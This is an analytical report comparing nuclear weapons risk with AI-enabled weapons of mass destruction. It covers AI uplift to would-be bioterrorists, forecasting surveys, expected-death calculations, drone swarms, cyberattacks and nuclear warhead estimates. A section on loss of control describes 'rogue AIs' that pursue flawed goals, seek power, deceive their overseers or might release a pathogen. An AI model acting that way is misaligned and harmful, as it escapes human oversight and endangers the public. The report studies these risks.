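# Nuclear weapons proliferation and AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction: how the risks compare

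## The weapons and terms in the comparison

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which allow a small force to kill or injure very many people at once. Nuclear proliferation is the growth of existing nuclear arsenals or the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, and governments have tried to contain it since the 1940s. AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, a newer concern, are weapons of the same four kinds that someone could make or use only, or more easily, with help from an AI system. Deciding how much money and diplomatic effort each danger deserves requires comparing them, which is difficult because governments already own nuclear weapons, while nobody has yet built most of the AI-enabled ones.

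Two events in early 2026 made the comparison urgent. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February, and SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute that estimates the world's arsenals each year, judged that the framework of strategic nuclear arms control had collapsed. On 26 January, Dario Amodei had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems were approaching, or might already have, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Fortune (2026) noted that he had voiced such fears for years. He has a commercial interest in people believing his products are powerful, but Anthropic and some of its competitors now pay for filters that block dangerous biological answers. Amodei puts the cost for some Claude models at close to 5% of the expense of running them.

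### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The usual definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments, which the Security Council had created the year before, needed to distinguish them from conventional weapons. It covers atomic explosives, weapons of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or to the others listed. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), a yearbook chapter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reproduces the wording.

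The definition combines a fixed list with an open test. The list classifies weapons by how they work, not by how many people they kill. It therefore covers a nerve-gas attack that kills a dozen people but not the wartime firebombing of Tokyo, which killed up to 100,000 according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). The Office, which advised the US Congress, still defended the category because one missile or aircraft carrying such a weapon can kill as many people as thousands of planeloads of ordinary bombs, and because most states have renounced these weapons by treaty but have not renounced conventional arms. It also warned that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in lethality and military use, and that people group them together too readily.

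Help from an AI system does not create a fifth kind of weapon. A pathogen produced with a chatbot's help is a biological weapon under the 1948 wording, just as it would be if its maker had learned everything from textbooks. AI matters to the comparison because it may change who can make such weapons.

### How the four kinds differ

A nuclear weapon can be more than a million times as powerful as the same weight of conventional explosive. It kills by blast, heat and radiation, and it can also produce fallout, radioactive debris that drifts well beyond the area of the explosion. Chemical weapons are poisons that act on the skin, lungs, nerves or other organs. According to UNODA's *What are biological weapons*, a biological weapon generally combines a disease-causing organism or a toxin with a way to deliver it. Radiological weapons disperse radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.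 The Office of Technology Assessment considered them much closer to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones because they contaminate land and poison living things but leave buildings standing. It added that an attack on a nuclear power station could have the same effect on a far larger scale. SIPRI has since recorded repeated attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants.

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes industrial plant that is expensive and hard to conceal. SIPRI puts the world's stock in 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, not all of it in weapons. It also notes that any state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce such material. The need for this material is therefore an almost absolute barrier for an individual, while for an industrial state, producing it is largely a political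 choice. Chemical, radiological and biological weapons have no equivalent bottleneck. According to UNODA's *Weapons of mass destruction*, the chemical weapons of the First World War were mostly well-known commercial chemicals in standard shells. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. Many disease organisms occur in nature, though making a weapon takes much more than obtaining an organism.

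That distance explains why so few people have managed it. Chemical and biological programmes, like nuclear ones, tended to be large undertakings, and the exceptions involved unusual skill. Amodei cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the American anthrax letters of 2001, apparently the work of Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher. Neither attack used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to the attackers' inability to obtain one. Two cases cannot settle whether he is right, but they show that a well-organised group or a single insider can acquire a weapon on the 1948 list and still kill far fewer people than the term "weapons of mass destruction" implies.

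The worst-case death toll of a biological attack depends mostly on whether the disease is contagious. *How biological weapons work*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, distinguishes diseases that pass between people, such as smallpox and plague, from anthrax, which does not. Anthrax, like chemical and radiological agents, harms only the people the released material reaches. The amount released does not limit how many people a contagious disease can harm. If each patient infects more than one other person on average, the outbreak grows until immunity or public-health measures stop it, and it may cross any border, including the attacker's own. This is why estimates of deaths from a biological attack run from a handful into the millions, a far wider range than for a chemical attack.

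How hard it is to identify an attacker depends on the type of weapon. Satellites can detect a missile launch, so the victim of a nuclear missile strike would normally know within minutes where it came from. A nuclear bomb hidden in a ship would leave investigators with much less evidence. Chemical attacks leave evidence, but establishing responsibility is slow. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the 1993 ban, concluded only years afterwards that Syria had used chemical weapons repeatedly from 2014. Biological attacks are the hardest to trace. UNODA notes that a suspicious outbreak could be natural, accidental or deliberate, and that telling which would be difficult. Even for Covid-19, which has been studied closely, SIPRI reports that a World Health Organization advisory group still found the investigations into its origin inconclusive in 2025, more than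 five years after the outbreak began.

### Warheads, arsenals and deterrence

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes, and a delivery system, such as a ballistic missile, cruise missile or aircraft, carries it to the target. SIPRI separates several counts of warheads that public debate often conflates. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile includes these and adds warheads in central storage that a state could deploy after some preparation. The total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Somewhat more than half of the deployed warheads are on high alert, on ballistic missiles that crews can launch at short notice. The number of high-alert warheads is relevant to the risk of a launch in error, and the size of the stockpile to how long and how destructive a war could become. All the figures are estimates, since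 governments have grown more secretive about their arsenals.

States justify these forces by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. The threat is credible only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive a first strike. Strategists call this second-strike capability, and states pursue it by putting missiles on submarines, moving launchers around on land, or standing ready to fire before incoming warheads arrive. High alert provides this readiness to fire, but it leaves leaders very little time to find out whether a warning is real.

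Some weapons weaken deterrence. SIPRI singles out missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. One such missile can threaten several of the other side's missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. SIPRI is equally concerned about missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a country under attack may be unable to tell which kind is coming. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People dispute whether deterrence is the reason, and the parties to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons reject the doctrine outright.

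Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals, and SIPRI found that all nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening theirs in 2025. Nuclear latency is the position of a state that has the material and skills to build a weapon but has not done so. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses both kinds of proliferation. Most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed members undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Most of the disagreements that SIPRI lists among the treaty's members now stem from the lack of progress on disarmament, so vertical proliferation strains the main barrier to horizontal proliferation.

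### Language models, design tools and uplift

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text and generates new text a small piece at a time. Further training makes it follow instructions, and recent models can also write software and use other programs to carry out long tasks. People can use one without technical training. Amodei worries less about models reciting facts than about models guiding a user for weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone who knows little about computers through a complicated repair.

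Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences. They predict the structure or behaviour of a molecule or propose a new one, which makes them valuable to drug researchers. Their users have mostly been specialists, who know what to ask for and can test the answer in a laboratory. Design tools might therefore increase the harm that experts could do, whereas language models might increase the number of people able to do serious harm. This distinction is weakening as language models become able to operate other software, including design tools.

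A trained model of either sort is a file of numbers, called its weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but they cannot count the copies of a file. The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because whoever holds the file still has to do the physical work of making a weapon.

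Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. One can express it as the difference between the two probabilities or as their ratio. Amodei uses a ratio when he reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Judging the danger from a ratio also requires the baseline probability, because doubling a chance of one in ten raises it to one in five, while doubling a chance of one in a million still leaves success very unlikely.

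Uplift also depends on what an attacker has "without it". Sceptics argued in 2023 that everything a language model could tell an attacker was already on Google, which if true would make the uplift nil. Amodei answers that certain key steps and much practical know-how were never available that way. By his account, the sceptics later objected that models supplied theory but could not help anyone acquire a weapon. To address both objections, a fair test should give the person without AI a search engine and include laboratory work as well as written questions.

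### Existing arsenals and unbuilt weapons

Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. He thought coming technologies such as genetic engineering would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, putting "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough was too strong. Amodei, who quotes him with approval, accepts that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise, but fears that AI will supply it.

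Amodei argues that AI could give the ability to cause a plague to people who have the motive. The two have rarely gone together. People with the ability have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose, so few of them want to use it, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. The objection he takes most seriously is that people given the ability still would not use it, because an attack that takes months demands patience, might infect the attacker, and offers little to someone with a particular enemy in mind. He accepts these points but calls them flimsy protection, since ideologically driven groups do plan patiently and a single success would be enough.

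If N people could each mount an attack, and each has a small independent probability p of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least "a single success" that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With invented figures of a million people and one chance in ten million each, that is about 9.5%. If p is ten times smaller, it is about 1%. Nobody has measured p, and N depends on how much uplift the models give, so the formula shows why a large number of potential attackers matters but doesn't establish that the danger is large.

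Nine governments hold about 12,187 nuclear warheads, and the weapons work. The uncertainty is whether leaders will use them, intentionally or through error in a crisis, and each leader's choice depends heavily on the others'. Threats of retaliation can deter these governments because each has a territory and a population to lose, but they do little against an individual whom investigators may never identify or who is prepared to die.

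The distinction between a few states and many individuals is imperfect. A government could use AI in a secret biological programme, with laboratories and staff that no lone attacker has. Fear of private groups with such weapons is also older than language models. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, forbids states to support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

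## Deciding which events to compare

Forecasters of nuclear war and forecasters of AI-enabled attacks have estimated the probabilities of very different events. On nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. On biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a similar survey about epidemics, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by people acting alone or in very small groups. The percentages below are the specialists' medians in the two surveys and Righetti's central estimates.

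| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Incidents involving nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | 2024 to 2045 | 5% over the whole period |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory test |
| Righetti | A lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus | Any one year | 0.15%, or about 1.0% if AI passes two capability thresholds |

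### Death tolls and accidents

Williams and colleagues chose a threshold of 10 million deaths because they wanted to study the capacity of nuclear weapons to destroy on that scale within minutes, and because they thought worst cases had received less attention than preventing any nuclear use. Their threshold would exclude a single bomb that killed 200,000 people in one city, although the other survey would include an epidemic with the same toll because its threshold is a hundred times lower.

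Accidents are a second source of mismatch. The phrase "incidents involving nuclear weapons" covers a war, a terrorist's bomb and a mistaken launch. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* also treats intentional and accidental use as parts of one risk that exists as long as the weapons do. "Human-caused epidemic", read literally, includes the accidental escape of a virus from a laboratory, but the institute's summary does not define the term. Whether the term includes accidents matters because AI could affect them too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of specialists who considered both bioweapons and accidental releases.

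A consistent rule is to count accidents that involve a weapon or a weapons programme on both sides of the comparison, and to leave out escapes from ordinary medical research, which may be just as deadly but do not involve weapons. This rule can't be applied to the existing 0.3% figure because nobody can separate its two parts after the fact, so it is safer to treat that number as an upper limit on the chance of a deliberate epidemic of that size.

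### Converting a forecast to a yearly probability

A probability over two decades and a probability for a single year need a common unit. Let P be the chance that an event happens at least once in n years, and suppose that the chance in each year is the same, p. Each year passes without the event with probability 1 − p, so all n years pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. That must equal 1 − P, which gives

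p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The nuclear survey's participants answered in the spring of 2024 about the period up to the start of 2045, so n is about 20.7. If P is 5%, p is 1 − 0.95^(1/20.7), or about 0.25% a year. The superforecasters' median of 1% becomes about 0.05% a year.

Dividing 5% by 20.7 gives 0.24%, which is close enough, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as P grows. Williams and colleagues cite a 1997 survey that put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years at 29%. For that estimate, division gives 0.58% a year, while the formula gives 0.68%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same equation to calculate the yearly chance that nothing happens, so a 30.1% chance of an event between 2023 and 2100 becomes a 99.54% chance of no event in each year.

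The formula also runs forwards. At 0.25% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear catastrophe in a century is about 22%. Open Nuclear Network compares this build-up to a frequent flyer who has one chance in a hundred of a long delay on each flight and who, after a hundred flights, has probably had one. (The chance is about 63%.)

The weak point is the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. The median specialist in the nuclear survey saw a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe, so the true risk presumably rises and falls with events. The assumption is worse for AI, because the epidemic forecast for 2028 rises fivefold if models pass a single test. That makes the 2028 figure a poor basis for estimating the risk through 2045.

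Different thresholds also distort comparisons between earlier nuclear surveys. In 2005, specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack of any size at 20% over ten years, or 2.2% a year. In 2022, another group put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%, or 0.11% a year. A reader who saw only the yearly rates might think that nuclear danger had fallen twentyfold. The threshold explains only part of the gap, because different people answered at different times.

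The 0.25% nuclear figure and the 0.3% epidemic figure are close, but they describe different risks, because the first is for events that kill more than 10 million people and the second is for events that kill more than 100,000. Any event above the higher threshold is also above the lower one, so the chance of a nuclear event that kills more than 100,000 must be at least 0.25%, and the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10 million must be at most 0.3%. The surveys alone therefore cannot show which danger is more likely at either threshold.

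Righetti's 90% range for the deaths from one successful epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, so roughly one in twenty would exceed 10 million. Applying that share to the 0.3% gives 0.015% a year, about a sixteenth of the nuclear figure, and applying it to the 1.5% gives 0.075%, a little under a third. Both results apply one author's judgement about lone attackers to a survey about all human-caused epidemics, and they would change a good deal if his estimate had a somewhat longer upper tail.

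### Expected deaths and the frequency-severity curve

The expected deaths per year from an event are its probability in a year multiplied by the deaths it would cause. Since the same kind of event can kill different numbers of people, the full calculation is to multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add the results.

A frequency-severity curve shows all these outcomes together. The horizontal axis gives a death toll, x, and the height of the curve gives the yearly chance of an event that kills at least x people. Engineers draw such curves for dams and nuclear reactors. The curve never rises as x increases, and the area under it is the expected number of deaths per year.

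A survey with one threshold gives one point on the curve. If the threshold is T and the yearly chance is p, the curve is at least p everywhere to the left of T, so the area under it is at least p × T. That minimum is 25,000 deaths a year for the nuclear survey (0.25% of 10 million) and 300 for the epidemic survey (0.3% of 100,000).

Both numbers are floors because they count each catastrophe at its threshold death toll, and the actual toll could be higher. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths in a successful epidemic. With that average, the epidemic survey implies 7,500 expected deaths a year, 25 times its floor. If nuclear catastrophes killed 100 million people on average (an invented figure), the nuclear number would be ten times its floor. The floors differ by a factor of about 80, but the ratio between the two dangers could be different.

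Estimates at more thresholds raise the floor. Adding the rough estimate above, a 0.015% chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million, raises the epidemic floor from 300 to about 1,800. This is a good reason to ask the same people about several thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes a 2022 tournament that did this, with questions ranging from a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people to human extinction.

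Expected deaths are by definition an average, so a median can understate them. Multiplying Righetti's 1.05% by his 2.5 million gives about 26,000 expected deaths a year, but he reports 14,000. He probably ran many simulations and reported the median, which lies well below the average when a few simulated outcomes are enormous. His 90% range reaches 305,000, so 14,000 probably understates the expected deaths his own assumptions imply.

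AI companies' published safety policies do little to help place the companies' risks on such a curve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a company should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, which amounts to a point on the curve. All twelve companies they reviewed scored below 25% on this, often because their limits relied on words such as "severe".

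Comparing expected deaths treats 25,000 deaths every year as equal to a 0.25% yearly chance of losing 10 million people at once, although the second could also cause governments and food supplies to collapse. For anyone who thinks this makes the second worse, the shape of the curve matters as well as the area under it.

### Total risk and the part AI adds

Righetti estimates the risk of bioterrorism at about 1.0% a year and 14,000 expected deaths with AI help, and 0.15% and 2,000 without it. The danger from AI can be measured as either the total risk with AI help or the increase due to AI, which is about 0.9 percentage points and 12,000 deaths.

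The total risk is the right figure for planning vaccines, disease surveillance or hospital capacity, since an epidemic is equally deadly whether or not AI helped to start it. The risk that AI adds is the right figure for deciding how strictly to control AI models, because it is the most that such controls could remove. The nuclear 0.25% is a total, so comparing it with the 0.9 points that AI adds sets the level of one risk against a change in another. A fair comparison would use the total for both risks or the added part for both.

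In the epidemic survey, it is easy to confuse the overall risk with the part AI adds. The 0.3% is the specialists' overall forecast for 2028. Most of them did not expect the relevant AI abilities to exist by then, so the figure mostly reflects a world without much AI help. The risk AI adds is closer to 1.2 percentage points, the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

Even that may be too high. When Williams and colleagues asked how a new policy would change the nuclear risk, they told participants to count only the policy's effects and ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments. Similarly, if AI matches expert virologists on a test, it has probably also improved at many other things, and a forecaster might raise their risk estimate because of all of them. Unless the specialists excluded those other improvements, the 1.2 points measure the effect of more advanced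 AI in general rather than of that one skill.

Righetti's estimate of the added risk covers engineered viruses used by lone attackers and very small groups, but leaves out anthrax and state programmes.

### Drone swarms

Most of the estimates concern biological weapons, but some writers would include other weapons on the AI side of the comparison. Zachary Kallenborn argued in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, and Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, call the case strong. The drones in such a swarm would coordinate with one another and choose and attack targets without further human decisions. Whittlestone and Clarke write that if these swarms qualify, they would pose the same dangers as other weapons of mass destruction, including terrorism and catastrophic war between major powers, and would be safer to transport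 and harder to detect than most.

Drones are not on the 1948 list, so they count as weapons of mass destruction only if their destructive effect is comparable to that of a listed weapon. The result depends on which listed weapon they are compared with. A few dozen armed drones could kill as many people as the Tokyo sarin attack did, but so could a truck bomb or a few men with rifles, and including every weapon that can match a small chemical attack would make the category meaningless.

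A drone swarm would have difficulty matching the death toll of an atomic bomb. A small drone carries a charge that kills one person or a few, so killing 100,000 people would take tens of thousands of drones that all got through. One nuclear-armed missile can cause as much destruction as thousands of planeloads of ordinary bombs, but a swarm has no such multiplier and, like conventional bombing, reaches a high toll by using a great many munitions.

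Limited range and defences add to the objection. Small battery-powered drones fly tens of kilometres at most, so an attacker would have to bring the launchers close to the target or buy larger aircraft. Defenders can also jam drones, shoot them down or catch them in nets. Kallenborn's side can reasonably reply that a jammer has less to disrupt when a drone needs no radio link, and cheap mass production might one day solve the problem of numbers.

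There is little evidence so far. Whittlestone and Clarke cite a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, according to which drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator hunted down retreating forces in Libya. The passage they quote gives no death toll. Drones have killed very many soldiers in Ukraine, but over years and usually a few at a time. When Russia has launched hundreds of long-range drones in a night, they have typically killed dozens of people or fewer. Most of these attacks did not use coordinated, autonomous swarms, so they do not refute Kallenborn, but they give little support for ranking swarms with nuclear weapons. On present evidence, swarms belong with conventional arms. An attack that killed thousands of people at once would be a reason to reconsider.

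### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks run by AI are a harder case because their effects depend on what they disable. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, discuss cyberwarfare as part of the military AI race, separately from bioterrorism. Their main worry about cyberwarfare is that automated attacks and counter-attacks could escalate before people have time to step in.

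Cyberattacks have caused very few known deaths. In 2015, attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, with no known deaths. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that an intruder had raised the dose of a caustic chemical at the town's water plant. An operator reversed the change at once, and some later accounts questioned whether there had been an intruder. The clearest fatal case followed a criminal attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024, after which a hospital trust concluded that a delayed test result had contributed to one patient's death.

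This history comes almost entirely from human attackers, and AI may make attacks faster and more numerous. A blackout lasting weeks could plausibly kill thousands by stopping water pumps, heating and medical equipment, and there is no precedent for estimating how likely that is. But an imagined chain of failures as destructive as an atomic bomb is not enough reason to treat software as comparably destructive. Cyberattacks are better treated as a separate danger, except that an attack used to obtain or set off one of the listed weapons counts under that weapon.

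### Nuclear use, loss of control and "AI catastrophe"

Nuclear use that AI helped to cause fits the definition of an AI-enabled weapon of mass destruction, so it could be counted on either side of the comparison. Whittlestone and Clarke mention that better data processing could expose hidden launch sites and so weaken second-strike capability, and that automated military decisions could leave people less chance to stop an escalation. Both risks belong on the nuclear side because Williams and colleagues asked about incidents with nuclear weapons whatever their cause. A forecaster who expected AI to cause one would already have included it in the 5%, so adding it to the AI side would count the same deaths twice.

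Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "rogue AIs" for systems that act against their developers' intent, and describe how one might pursue a flawed goal to extremes, seek power or deceive the people overseeing it. If a rogue AI released a pathogen, the deaths would belong on the biological curve, but there would be no human attacker. Estimates that start from a number of potential terrorists would leave out this event, and a filter that refuses dangerous requests from users might do nothing to prevent it. Events caused by rogue AIs therefore need their own probability, and those that involve no listed weapon fall outside the comparison.

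Surveys often combine all of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts over several anonymous rounds. One category groups cyberattacks with autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel estimated a 21% chance that this category would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if no one adopts new safeguards. The estimate was 21.5% for a second category, dangerous capabilities, which covers malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions. According to the paper's notes, an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both.

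A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly eighteen times the nuclear figure of 0.25%, but the two figures measure different things. The survey defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. By Righetti's conversion, $100 billion corresponds to about 12,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about eighty times lower than the threshold for deaths. A cyberattack on banks could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have concentrated on one kind of harm and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also report averages, which a few very worried respondents can pull upwards, while the two forecasting surveys report medians.

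The 2022 tournament removed some of the confusion by asking about AI, nuclear weapons and biological agents in separate questions. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both specialists and superforecasters thought biological agents were the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe. But an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help could plausibly fall under either the AI or the biological question, so it is hard to tell how much of the tournament's AI risk comes from weapons.

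## Counting nuclear warheads and reading the trend

Almost every warhead figure in public debate is an outsider's estimate, and most of the estimates come from one small team. Kristensen and Korda, who supply SIPRI's figures in *World nuclear forces* (2026), also lead the nuclear project at the Federation of American Scientists and, with two colleagues, write the country surveys in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Agreement among SIPRI, the Federation and the *Bulletin* is therefore not independent confirmation. The Ukrainian news site Главком reports in *Аналітики оприлюднили карту ядерної зброї* (2026) that a UN scientific panel has since counted about 12,200 warheads, but that the panel also relied on the Federation.

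### How outsiders estimate a secret arsenal

Analysts count the launchers they can identify in commercial satellite images of missile bases, silo fields and submarine ports. This method matters most for China, which publishes no figures. In 2021, researchers outside government revealed three new fields with room for up to 320 missile silos (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted garages at bases for the DF-41, a truck-mounted intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and estimated that there are about 28 launchers.

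Estimating warheads from launcher counts requires assumptions, because photographs don't show how many warheads a missile carries. In its July 2026 table, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that each DF-41 carries three, or 84 in all, although some may carry only one to fly further. It also assumes that a third of the 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile, have a nuclear role, which adds 100 warheads, and that China has made about half the warheads meant for the new silos, which adds 150. These three assumptions account for 334 of the 620 warheads in its estimate for China.

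Images of a storage site may not show whether warheads are inside. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judged in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* that a nuclear storage site in Belarus was nearly complete, but as of January no public image had shown conclusively that Russian warheads were there.

A state cannot own more warheads than its uranium and plutonium would fill, so estimates of how much it has produced set a ceiling on its arsenal. This ceiling is useful for small programmes but almost useless for large ones. North Korea has probably made enough material for at least 90 warheads and assembled about 60. For Russia, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose estimates accompany Kristensen and Korda's chapter, puts the highly enriched uranium available for weapons at 672 tonnes, give or take 120. That margin of error is larger than the combined stocks of all the nuclear-armed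 states other than Russia and the United States. Estimates can also be wrong for programmes that ended long ago. The panel puts France's stock at about 25 tonnes, but a 2014 analysis of the French enrichment plant suggested 6 to 10.

Governments sometimes publish warhead figures, which can correct outside estimates. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States announced in 2018 that its stockpile had held 3,822 warheads in September 2017. The first Trump administration then stopped publishing the figures. When the Biden administration released those for the missing years, researchers learned that the country had dismantled far fewer warheads than they had assumed, only 184 in 2020. But disclosure is voluntary and becoming less common. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. Officials may also have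 reasons to describe a rival's forces as large. In 2020, US officials predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons that has still not happened, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The best evidence about Russia came from New START, under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces, meaning long-range missiles and bombers. These declarations provided a check on how many warheads the missiles carried, which satellites cannot do. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's ICBMs carry about 892 warheads, though they could carry about 1,092, and that its submarine missiles carry 704 of a possible 928. Both estimates assume that Russia's forces are still close to what it last reported under the treaty. That was reasonable in January 2026, a month before New START expired,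 but will become less so each year.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calculated that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60% after the treaty ended. Crews could arm bombers within hours or days, but loading the submarines would take months and the ICBMs several years. Much of that work would happen inside silos, submarines and storage buildings, so commercial satellite images would show little of it.

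The quality of the estimates therefore differs by country. The US stockpile figure is the most reliable because it is based on official disclosures. Estimates of Russia's strategic forces were almost as good until this year, but those of its shorter-range weapons have always been weaker. China's total depends heavily on assumptions about loading. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so there is almost nothing to check its estimate against. The world total of 12,187 is a sum of approximations, so its last two digits mean very little.

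### The nine arsenals in January 2026

| State | Deployed | In central storage | Military stockpile | Stockpile change since January 2025 | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | +91 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 0 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | +20 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 0 | 80 | 370 |
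| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | +10 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | 0 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | 0 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | +10 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | +131 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The figures come from SIPRI. A dash means none, a negligible number or no available estimate. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads and almost 86% of all warheads.

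In the year to January 2026, the world total of nuclear warheads fell by 54 while military stockpiles grew by 131. Both can happen because a retired warhead leaves the stockpile but stays in the total until it is dismantled. The total falls when more warheads are dismantled than built, even if stockpiles are growing.

During 2025, the number of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement fell by 135 in the United States and 130 in Russia, a combined drop of 265. But SIPRI added 131 warheads to its stockpile count and, for the first time in this table, included about 80 retired French warheads, so the overall total fell by 54. Dismantling retired warheads does not reduce the number any government could fire, so the falling total is a poor measure of danger.

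Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than retired ones are dismantled, but they do not name a year. The United States and Russia have 2,362 warheads waiting to be dismantled, which would take about nine years at 265 a year. Unless the two countries retire more weapons, the total number of warheads must stop falling by the mid-2030s, and any growth in stockpiles would then increase it.

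The global total could start rising sooner. If China reached 1,000 warheads by the start of 2030, it would be adding 95 a year, and India and North Korea together added about 20 in 2025. At those rates, the total would rise if dismantlement fell below about 115 warheads a year, a little under half its recent pace. Kristensen and Korda already see dismantlement slowing. An increase starting around 2030 is plausible, but it depends on a projection for China that may not come true.

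### China

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, yet SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 warheads in 2025. The Pentagon's figure stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024, and it described production as slower than in earlier years. It still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. At 20 a year, China would not reach 1,000 until the mid-2040s, so the projection depends on much faster production.

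China might put the extra warheads in its new silos. The *Bulletin* estimates that the three new fields have 320 launchers and 150 warheads. One warhead for each of the other 170 launchers would bring China's total to about 790. Korda also reports that China is more than doubling its silos for the DF-5, an older and heavier missile, to about 50. The *Bulletin* lists 23 DF-5 launchers now, and one version of the missile carries up to five warheads, so 27 more launchers could add as many as 135, for a total of about 925. China could reach 1,000, but it would have to load nearly every silo it is building or put several warheads on missiles that now seem to carry one.

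Plutonium is another constraint on China's arsenal. China stopped producing it for weapons in 1991 and has about 2.9 tonnes available. Two new reactors at Xiapu could let it resume production, and Korda notes that recent satellite images suggest the first may be running.

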